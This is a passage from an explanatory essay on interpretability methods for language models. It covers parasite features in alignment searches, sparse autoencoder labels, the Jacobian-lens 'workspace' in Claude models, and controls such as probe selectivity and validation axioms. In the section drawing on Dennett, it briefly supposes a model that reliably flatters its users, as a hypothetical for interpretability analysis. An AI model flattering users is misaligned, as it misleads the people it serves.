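| No carry, (−1, 1) | Carry, (1, −1) | (1, 1) | +10 |
| Carry, (1, −1) | No carry, (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −10 |
| Either | Same class | No move | 0 |

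Every entry matches the school algorithm, but the swaps between classes work by moving the sum to a corner where no ordinary sum lies. If we copied both coordinates, a sum without a carry would land where sums with a carry normally are, and the landscape implies that its answer would stay the same. The same thing happened with the three neurons, where part of a difference had an effect that the whole difference did not.

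Moving a sum into the region where answers rise by 10 also seems to have the same effect whatever the sum. Since the researchers picked the sums at random, some presumably had a carry already. A carry from adding two digits is never more than one, so a real carry variable could not add another ten to their answers.

Subject-verb agreement in Pythia looks quite different. Activations from sentences with singular subjects already lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. Copying the feature from a plural sentence into a singular one moves the activation to where plural sentences normally lie, and the verb becomes plural. The reverse holds for copying from singular to plural.

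The most persuasive evidence may be in an appendix, where the researchers trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9. Every map was at least 96.6% accurate. With the map for 3, copying the carry from 18 + 11 to 27 + 64 should turn 91 into 88, and no method of addition gives a carry that effect. Success with 10 therefore doesn't show that the model connects the carry with ten, because the same search also succeeds with every number from 1 to 9. But this doesn't show that the model lacks such a connection, as the researchers acknowledge by saying only that the other numbers "suggest" a parasite.

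### Deleting the plane

Finally, the researchers deleted the plane by removing both coordinates from the residual stream in layer 20, then checked the model's sums. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. As a control, they deleted ten random planes from the same layer, which left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13.

Deleting this plane made the model get about three more sums in a thousand wrong. If ones digits are equally likely, 45% of sums involve a carry, so a model that relied on the plane for carry information should have got a large share of its sums wrong without it. The loss is slightly bigger than expected from the random planes, so the plane may have some minor role, but it isn't necessary for addition.

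Deleting Schiffman's agreement axis, by contrast, badly damaged the models' choice of verbs. Manipulating either the axis or the carry plane changes the output, but only the axis proved necessary for the model's ordinary behaviour.

A small loss is weaker evidence than a large one, however, because language models can compensate for missing parts. *Parasite Features* concedes this in a footnote. Later layers might recompute the carry from the digits, or the model might hold a second copy of it elsewhere, as in the network with copy nodes A and B. Deleting the direction would then cause little loss even if the model normally uses it.

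The test is also unavailable for the gender feature. A model that never follows the invented rule can't get worse at it.

### What "causally unrelated" means

A parasite feature connects directions that are causally independent in the model's ordinary operation. *Parasite Features* uses "causally independent" informally, and says so, because independence is hard to define in a network where everything in a layer feeds into the next. It gives two conditions that it treats as sufficient but not necessary. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, such as gender and verb number, so that a competent model should process them separately. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

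The condition about training data relies on what a competent model *should* do, but interpretability researchers often want to know whether a model does something it shouldn't. Suppose a model that assesses loans lets an applicant's gender affect the amount. Gender and the ability to repay are distinct, so a researcher who assumed that the model kept them apart would dismiss a true and important finding as a parasite. For verbs we don't need the assumption, because a behavioural test refutes the invented rule without any theory of features. When we change "man" to "woman" in the sentence, the model still predicts "is".

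Llama's sums can't settle whether it uses a carry digit, since they would be the same either way. The condition about training data doesn't help either, because the rules of arithmetic relate carrying a one to adding ten, and a model could reasonably connect them.

The case against the carry feature therefore depends on how the directions interact, which researchers can test by intervention. The landscape is fairly good evidence, because moving a sum from one group to the other, without going towards the corners, did not change its answer. The right angle between the two diagonals is less informative than it looks, because stretching a plane changes its angles, so directions that are perpendicular in the plot need not be perpendicular in the network. The researchers' comparison with number agreement is more useful, because on the same kind of map, the number-agreement sentences fell in the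 regions that match their verbs.

The *definition* used in the diagnosis, at least, already assumes the knowledge that the causal test was meant to supply. To know that two directions are unrelated in ordinary operation, we would have to know whether and how the model gets from one to the other, and a researcher who knew that would have little need for DAS. Makelov and colleagues were in a similar position, since they could call their direction illusory mainly because Wang and colleagues had already traced the circuit.

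The *evidence* requires much weaker assumptions. Without knowing how Llama adds, we can check whether ordinary sums lie where they should, whether the carry can be made to add 3, and what happens without the plane. A proposed feature can fail these checks, and number agreement is an example of one that passes. The results here make it unlikely that the model depends on this plane for its carries.

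These tests can't rule out a carry digit with a backup. If the model had two copies and either was enough, then moving a sum from one group to the other in this plane, or deleting the plane, might change nothing. The results with other numbers wouldn't settle the question, because they show how flexible the map is, not what the model does. To tell an unused direction from a duplicated one, researchers would have to find the other copy and change both together, as Schiffman did when deleting a subspace at two positions in the names task.

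Finding a parasite in one place also doesn't settle whether the real variable exists somewhere else. *Parasite Features* suggests that Llama might represent the carry non-linearly, in which case neither a rotation nor a stretched plane would find it. Researchers would then need a more flexible map to find the carry, but that flexibility would also make it easier to find another parasite.

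## Named features and a named workspace in language models

Researchers named the carry digit before they searched for it, but most named features of current language models were found first and named later. A sparse autoencoder picks out thousands of directions without using a hypothesis about any of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Its encoder uses the activations to compute one number, called a latent, for each direction, and nearly all latents are zero at any particular word. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its latent and adds the results. Training adjusts both parts to keep the sum close to the original activations and the number of nonzero latents small. In this literature, a feature is usually one latent together with its direction.

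### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature, researchers run the language model on a large body of text and collect the passages where the latent is most active. A person or a second language model then describes what the passages have in common. Researchers score the description automatically by asking a language model to use it to predict which new passages will activate the latent.

The input half of a variable's causal role is what sets the variable, and the output half is what the variable changes. The passages and the score are evidence only for the input half. Researchers can test the output half by amplifying the feature. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" in one of its Claude models, and the model then brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. But each feature needs a separate experiment, and labels typically come without one.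 Amplification also pushes a feature far above its usual values, so it may not show what the feature does in ordinary text.

The words a feature promotes can be unrelated to the text that activates it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) estimated which words each feature's direction makes Anthropic's models more likely to produce, on average over many contexts. One feature, labelled "numeric constraints and ranges", is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". Its direction promotes "limit" and "limits", so both the text that activates it and the words it promotes fit the label. Another feature is active on the loop variable in a certain kind of computer program, but the words its direction promotes have nothing to do with loops.

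At most about 15% of the features in any layer pointed clearly to a few words, excluding features that only prompt the very next word. The other features may still have effects that fit their labels. For example, a feature that tracks page numbers could act on punctuation or on other internal variables, but its label isn't evidence that it does.

### Labels for random networks

The input half of a causal role is easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information in its input, so nearly any property of a text can be computed by some function of the activations. An autoencoder can't find every such function, but it may find enough to produce plausible labels.

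Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia models of many sizes in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They randomised the weights in several ways, trained autoencoders on both the random and the trained models, and labelled the features with the same automatic method. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained models. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations about equally well.

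These labels may still be correct. A random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so a latent may respond to a single word, and "the word 'river'" is an easy label to write and to predict from. That label would be correct, but we would learn nothing from it about what training had put into the model. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient. They recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract features are. The feature for numeric constraints would probably do well on such a measure, since "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane" share no words.

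*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. One baseline freezes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the rest, and another does the same with the encoder. In a test that selects five latents and uses them to recognise a property of the text, these autoencoders did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones.

A second test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much the model's predictions change. The frozen versions did moderately worse on this test, but a version whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points closely matched an ordinary trained autoencoder and sometimes beat it. This test does intervene on the model, but on all the features at once. A reconstruction close enough to the original will preserve the predictions whatever directions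 it is made of, so a good result is weak evidence for any single label.

### Different seeds, different features

The same model can also yield different lists of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found this dependence on the seed in three language models, on two datasets and with several autoencoder designs.

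Two autoencoders can learn different features from the same activations without either being wrong. Suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to its activations for anything red and (0, 1) for anything square, so a red square gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with one direction for red and one for square needs two active latents to reconstruct this. If it also has a diagonal direction, it needs only one, and training favors using fewer. An autoencoder with room for only some combinations may learn a latent for red squares under one random seed and for blue circles under another, and it can reconstruct the activations well in both cases.

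The label "red" is then misleading in the autoencoder with a diagonal direction, because that latent may be inactive on red squares, where another latent activates instead. Someone who used the "red" latent to monitor for redness would miss them. The model represents red the same way in both cases, and the red-square feature belongs to the autoencoder. If we can translate between the two lists, the difference is harmless in the sense of the earlier section on small networks, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the model has a feature for red squares.

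We can't tell from good overall performance which list we have. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

### What defenders can say

Some of the instability comes from the design of the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type, which penalises the total size of the latents, was more stable across seeds than the popular TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest ones. The difference remained when both had the same number of active latents. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a method by Fel and colleagues for learning stable sets of features in vision models. A stable method would answer the objection that there are several candidates, but it could still find the same uninformative features every time, including in a random network.

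Defenders can also make the weaker claim that features are useful for suggesting hypotheses. Peng and colleagues recommend in their title using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, "not to act on known concepts". This is sensible, because a feature that suggests a hypothesis is useful even if it is one of several possible features, provided that someone then tests the hypothesis by other means. Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude that an autoencoder gives a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

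The most direct reply is to measure the output half, one feature at a time, against a suitable baseline, as Gurnee and colleagues did. They fed feature directions into the next block of neurons and compared the size of the result with that for random directions. The block amplified the features that point most clearly to particular words much more than it amplified random directions, but it amplified the half that point least clearly about as much as random ones.

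This test separates some features from chance, which the labelling scores often fail to do. But it doesn't confirm a feature's label, because strongly amplifying a direction could have an effect that doesn't match its label. To confirm the label, we would have to change the latent within its normal range and see whether the named behaviour changes, then check that deleting the latent damages that behaviour.

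### Whether there is a list to find

Autoencoders would be easier to judge if we knew that a correct list of features existed. The strong feature hypothesis is that everything a network does is computation with features, and that each feature is a direction with its own function. The most ambitious version adds that each feature has a meaning people can understand. The hypothesis goes beyond the claim that all features are directions, because it implies that the features explain everything the network does. If the hypothesis were true, we would expect a large, well-tuned autoencoder to converge on the correct list whatever its random seed.

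One argument against the ambitious form is that it leads to a regress. Suppose we explain how a model understands sarcasm by saying that a sarcasm feature becomes active. We then have to explain why the rest of the network treats that activation as being about sarcasm. If we say that another feature recognises it, the same question arises about that feature. At some point we have to describe what the network does with the activation. On this view, a feature gets its meaning from its function, so labels based only on the inputs that activate it leave out what gives it meaning.

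The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed a designer of chess programs who criticized a rival's program for thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and helped people predict the program's moves, but no line of the program contained that rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together. Similarly, a language model might reliably flatter its users without having a flattery feature. A researcher who found no such feature would be wrong to conclude that the model had no tendency to flatter.

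The strong hypothesis is hard to test because its defenders can always suppose that nobody can interpret the missing features, or that each occupies several dimensions. The best evidence against it would be a mechanism whose function we can identify but that no set of features describes well. The evidence for single directions, such as the agreement axis, supports only the weak claim that networks represent some things this way. Dennett's example doesn't undermine that claim, but it means that a role description can be true of a model's behaviour even when no single feature realises that role.

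### Starting from the role

Gurnee and colleagues worked in the other direction. They took a role from neuroscience and looked for something in a language model that occupies it. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without our being aware of them. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, from which all the processes can read. The paper tests for five functional properties of such information:

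- **Report:** the system can put it into words.
- **Modulation:** an instruction can bring it to mind.
- **Reasoning:** it carries the intermediate steps of a calculation or inference.
- **Flexible generalisation:** many different operations can use the same piece of information.
- **Selectivity:** routine processing can do without it.

It also tests for three structural properties, which are a limited range of layers, limited capacity and broadcast to many parts of the network.

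The researchers searched using only the first property. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would change the final layer's activations at the same word and later ones, then averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix, J. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix, which converts final activations into a score for every word, gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens. The "J-space" consists of all sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

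Unlike distributed alignment search, this procedure derives its directions from general text and does not fit them to the tests that follow. Nobody adjusted the "spider" direction to make it control the number of legs in the model's answer. The theorem about unrestricted maps therefore has little bearing on these tests, and a successful swap is less likely to be a parasite.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

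Most of the tests use a swap. The experimenter measures how strongly the activations point along two words' directions, exchanges the two values and leaves everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

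Swapping the animals worked a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. If the spider direction simply contained some "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it computes the number.

The more important control tests whether the J-space is special or whether any representation of a spider would work. The researchers measured concepts without the lens, by averaging the activations that each concept produces, and split each result into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then repeated two experiments with each part. In one, the model is told to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The swap succeeds if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the swap changes an unspoken step of reasoning and succeeds if the model's top answer changes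 to match the new step.

| What the experimenters swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming experiment and 10–15% in the other, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the part outside it works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

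The lens selects directions that make the model say particular words, so the part of a concept inside the J-space should affect what the model names more than the remainder does. This makes the naming result less surprising. The reasoning result is better evidence, because the swapped word is different from the answer.

To test flexible generalisation, the researchers applied the same swap to prompts that use one concept in different ways. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such operations, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases and swaps between numbers never worked, so the results support "available to many operations" well for countries but not at all for numbers. The paper suggests that the model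 may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens misses.

The evidence for modulation is mixed. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared at the top of the lens's list. Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. But mentioning a concept in the prompt had nearly as much effect as asking the model to think about it. Telling the model to ignore the concept as irrelevant reduced its presence, so instructions have some effect beyond priming.

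### What any shared layer would do

Transformers have some of these properties almost automatically. Every component can read what earlier ones added to the residual stream, so anything in it is available to many processes. An ordinary direction in a late layer can affect what the model says. A network that answers questions in two steps must carry the result of the first step somewhere. If any shared place with these properties counted as a workspace, the whole residual stream would qualify, and so would its equivalent in nearly any language model.

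Limited capacity doesn't rule out much either. The lens finds about 25 active directions at a time, which explain less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. But every layer has some limit, and the J-space by definition contains only sums of a few directions. A test with lists of words is more informative. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read were present at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list changed from animals to colours, the animal words disappeared within a few words.

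Workspace theorists also expect information to enter the workspace suddenly, which they call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input for one country with the input for another. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled near one country or the other. This shift was slightly earlier and sharper in the J-space, but it also occurred in the remaining activations, so it is a property of the middle layers as a whole more than of a workspace within them.

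Evidence of broadcast needs a careful baseline. The next block of neurons amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the lens should be expected to find directions with large internal effects, so the wide influence of these directions may partly result from how the researchers chose them.

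This selection effect can be large even in a network with nothing like a workspace. Suppose a layer has 100 activations, and the rest of the network multiplies one of them by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. If a word's score is the sum of the 100 results, its lens direction is (10, 1, 1, …, 1). A step of length one in that direction grows to about 7.1, while a random step of the same length typically grows to about 1.4, so the lens direction is amplified about five times as much.

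Selection can't explain the whole result, because the lens chooses directions the same way in early layers, where the next block amplifies them no more than random ones. But the paper's comparison directions, such as random directions and the outputs of single neurons, were not selected for their effect on the output. A fairer baseline would be directions that have equally large average effects but don't correspond to words.

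The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that copy J-space directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. When they disabled these heads, the rate at which the model reported a concept planted in its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers didn't reduce the rate. This result is harder to attribute to selection by the lens, because the effect depends on which heads are disabled.

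### Routine tasks

Selectivity is the property a shared layer would be least likely to have by default. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The same pattern held across eight passages. If we replaced the whole layer with one from a French passage, we would expect the continuation to change as well.

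"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it made no difference. So seeing a word in the lens is not enough to show that the model is using it, just as a feature's label is not enough to show what the feature does.

The researchers next deleted the ten strongest lens directions at each word, except those for words the model was about to output. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and on judging sentiment barely changed. The researchers describe the tasks that were largely unaffected as "automatic" and those that were impaired as requiring flexible reasoning.

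This description could become trivial, because the paper suggests that we might define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. With a definition like that, automatic tasks would not need the chosen directions, whichever directions we chose. The claim is informative only if we classify the tasks before testing whether they need the J-space, as the researchers did for the Spanish passages. They admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. Their examples of automatic tasks include recalling a fact in one step, yet deleting the J-space directions substantially lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

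### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can express. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, meaning ones available for report and reasoning. A privileged stream is a set that is also unified, for example because its members compete for entry and affect the rest of the model through the same mechanisms. A workspace in the full sense of the theory also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them. They find strong evidence for a privileged set but only suggestive evidence for a stream. For example, the representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might be accessible for different reasons and have little influence on each other, and the lens would still pick out both.

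Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the full architecture, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified separate modules or the mechanism by which information enters the J-space. Without knowing that mechanism, we can't tell whether there is one stream or several collections of useful directions.

The J-space may also not be the best candidate for the role. It has a direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". The researchers built a second lens that covers about 12,700 whole words, and its swaps worked about as well as the original ones on concepts with single-entry names. They propose measuring the distance between two such spaces by how differently the spaces approximate the activations the model actually produces. Two spaces could be close by this measure even if they had no direction in common, so it offers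 one way to check whether it matters which rival candidate is chosen.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, are more enthusiastic, calling the finding a landmark. They also list differences from the brain. The J-space is a set of directions in units that also have other functions, not a dedicated population of cells, and a transformer has no loops that sustain activity within a single pass. Neel Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model.

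How loosely we define the role matters more to Dehaene and Naccache than to most interpretability researchers, because they hold that being conscious of something just is having it enter the workspace. If a shared layer with a few useful directions counted as a workspace, a system could qualify as conscious almost as easily as Putnam's rock did. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether these models have subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

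## Controls and standards that give a role claim content

A causal-role description is informative only to the extent that it could have been false of the network we are studying. If any shared layer counted as a workspace, for example, finding one would teach us nothing about a particular model, and equally loose criteria for features, circuits or algorithms would have the same result. In principle, we can measure how informative a description is by comparing how often networks that have the described variable pass a test for it with how often networks that lack it pass.

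### How much we learn from a passed test

Suppose researchers use a swap test to look for a carry variable in networks that all add correctly. In a hypothetical case, 90% of the networks that have the variable pass, and so do 90% of those that lack it. The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so a pass is no evidence either way. If only 5% of the networks without the variable pass, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

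We multiply the ratio by the odds we gave before the test. If we thought that one network in five had a carry variable, those odds were 1 to 4. A pass with a ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 4, a probability of about 82%. With a ratio of 1, the probability stays at 20%. Both tests are equally good at detecting the variable when it is present, so they differ only in how often networks without it pass, which I'll call the false-pass rate.

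Newman's objection and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues describe cases where both rates are 100%, so the ratio is 1.

The false-pass rate is hard to measure because we need networks that do the task but are known to lack the variable. Networks with random weights are easy to make, but they can't do the task, so a test that separates them from trained networks may only be detecting some effect of training. We usually don't know whether a trained language model has the variable, which is why we need the test. Researchers can train small networks to run a known algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues did with three pairs of shapes, but a test may make different errors on a large model.

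We would also need many networks that lack the variable. If we tested 20 and none passed, the false-pass rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so we could claim a likelihood ratio of only about 6. Most of the standards researchers have proposed either use a substitute for the false-pass rate or add requirements that should lower it.

### Control tasks

Researchers who study probes faced this problem first. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because these tags are random, a probe can only learn them by memorising each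 word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest could have learned nearly any tags. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang made a similar point to the theorem about alignment maps six years before it, noting that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

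We can control a causal test by running the same search for a role that nobody believes the network contains. *Parasite Features* did this with carries worth 1 to 9. Every map was at least 96.6% accurate, so the selectivity of the map for 10 was at most 3.4 points.

Random labels would have been too weak a control for parasites, which need a property that divides the inputs into tight, well-separated groups. Gender divides nouns this way, but random labels probably wouldn't. A search that made gender control the verb would therefore fail with random labels and appear selective. A better control is a real property that the model represents but the task doesn't require.

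*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising a state's position in the chain. To check for this shortcut, one control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at that position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

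*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption, built into control tasks, that a representation can't contain the random labels. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. Doubting the assumption is reasonable, because a random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, and activations often identify the word. A high score on the control can therefore come from the representation as well as from the probe.

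*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Even if the representation does encode the property, the network may not use it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) looked for a direction that records which cue a model received, and tested whether it affects the model's explanation of itself. Swaps along this direction had less than 0.1% of the effect of changing the cue, and a control direction with no information about the cue had a larger effect than the cue direction.

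### Description length

Selectivity varies with the size of the probe, so researchers had to adjust the probe until the comparison looked sensible. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how many bits it takes to specify the tags to someone who already has the activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags. If they share a probe that gives the right tag a probability of *p*, Alice can send that tag in −log₂ *p* bits. This is one bit when *p* is 1/2 and about 0.01 bits when *p* is 0.99. Bob doesn't have her probe, however, so she has to send that too:

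description length = bits for the probe + the sum of −log₂ *p*(right tag) over all words

A simple rule costs little to send, and a long list of memorised cases costs a lot.

Voita and Titov also calculated the length without describing the probe directly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those tags, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks. If the pattern is easy to learn, the tags soon take few bits to send. The two calculations led to the same conclusions.

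Without a probe, encoding the tags for the roughly 950,000 training words would take about 5,100 kilobits. In ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on the real tags and 91.9% accurate on the random ones, but the description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 kilobits for the random ones. One layer lower, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real tags still had the shorter description (163 kilobits against 267).

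We could score an alignment map in the same way, by adding the bits needed to describe the map to the bits needed to correct its predictions about swaps. The maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof would take a huge number of bits to describe, because they deal with every combination of inputs separately. But the parasite maps that stretch a plane need only three more numbers than a rotation, so they would take only slightly more bits than a map for a real variable. The map that makes circuit M∗ match circuit M is a single logic gate.

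The length of a map's description also depends on the language we use. Rotations have short descriptions in linear algebra, and a gate has a short description in logic. Choosing the language raises the same difficulty as choosing which properties are natural.

### Information, use and error

Control tasks and description lengths measure the evidence for a claim, but they leave open what it means for activations to represent something. Harding addressed this in *Operationalizing Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). As *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains, she proposed three conditions for activations to represent a property in a system that is doing a task:

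- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to do the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

The condition about information excludes very little, since even a transformer with random weights preserves nearly all the information in its input. The condition about use excludes idle records, such as the tape attached to the device that always outputs zero. But it doesn't specify a reliable test for use, and parasites show that a successful swap isn't one.

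A feature that can misrepresent a sentence can help explain a model's errors. Suppose a model writes "The key next to the cabinets are". If the number direction has its plural value at that point, the model has probably mistaken the subject for a plural and chosen the verb accordingly. If the direction has its singular value, something went wrong later. With a flexible enough map, a researcher could instead define a coordinate that has the correct value for every sentence, but it couldn't explain such errors because its value would be the same whichever verb the model chose.

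*Use and usability* (2026) shows why a response can't be an error if we consider only the information it carries. Suppose a brain area responds to both faces and objects that look like faces. Its response reliably indicates "a face or something like one", which is true in either case. We can call the response to an object an error only if we add that the area's task is to detect faces, or that the rest of the brain uses the response as a signal that a face is present.

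English grammar provides such a standard for the number state because it determines which verb form is correct. It's much less clear what would count as an error for the feature labelled "numeric constraints and ranges". If the feature responds to a phrase that doesn't fit the label, we could call the response an error or change the label.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the condition about misrepresentation, arguing that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing and so isn't needed to diagnose a representation. It also argues that tying the conditions to a task makes them less general. These arguments may be right about the concept of representation, but experimenters should still look for errors, because in those cases the subject's number differs from the number the model acts on. The conditions also don't guarantee a unique feature, since two copies of the same signal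 could satisfy all of them.

### Checking every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set a standard for explanations of a whole network. They divide the network into components, such as layers, and write the explanation as a program with the same number of steps. An abstraction function reads activations as symbols, such as "plural". A concretisation function writes symbols back as activations. There are four axioms, which must each hold for nearly all inputs:

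1. **Prefix equivalence:** if we run the program from the start to any step, we get the symbols that we read from the network at that point.
2. **Component equivalence:** if we read the symbols from the network just before a step and run only that step of the program, we get the symbols that we read from the network just after it.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** if we run the program up to any step, write its symbols into the network and let the network finish, the output stays the same.
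4. **Component replaceability:** the output also stays the same if we replace only one component of the network with its step in the program.

The axioms about prefixes are needed because small errors accumulate. If each of ten steps independently goes wrong on 2% of inputs, all ten are right on only about 82% of inputs (0.98¹⁰). Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a network for modular addition gave evidence much like that required for single components, but none for prefixes. They also criticise interchange-intervention accuracy because it compares outputs without directly checking whether the intermediate states agree.

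They applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, so there were at most 32 ways to assign true or false to the variables. They concluded that this transformer first identifies the clauses and then tries different assignments.

Researchers can check the axioms with little compute by running the network on many inputs and counting failures. If there are no failures in 1,000 inputs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But this is a rate across inputs to one network, so it doesn't measure the false-pass rate, which concerns other networks that do the task in a different way.

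The four axioms can also be trivially satisfied, because they put no limit on the abstraction and concretisation functions. This is possible for any program that gives the same answers as the network and has the right number of steps, provided every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input. The abstraction function can recover the input from the activations and return the program's symbols at that step. The concretisation function can map those symbols to the activations from any input that produces them. Two inputs with the same symbols at some step must get the same answer from the program, and therefore from the network, so replacing one input's activations with the other's at that step never changes the output. All four axioms then hold perfectly.

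Restricting the two functions, for example to linear ones, would block this construction, but researchers would have to justify the restriction. The axioms also don't test what would happen if a symbol had a different value, because they always compare the program and the network on the same input. Swaps do test this, so it makes sense to use both. Palumbo and colleagues regard causal abstraction as complementary to their approach and describe their axioms as a minimal set that may not always be sufficient.

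### A shared benchmark

Methods are hard to compare when researchers test them on different data. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. They fixed the pairs of inputs for the swaps, because the choice of pairs largely determines what a swap tests. For the names task, they also kept a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A map that exploits how particular names affect the activations should fail on it, as the map for untrained Pythia did.

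The benchmark also reports whether each model can do the task. GPT-2 Small got almost no additions right, so searching it for a carry digit would make little sense. A swap test alone might not reveal this failure, since even untrained models can pass one.

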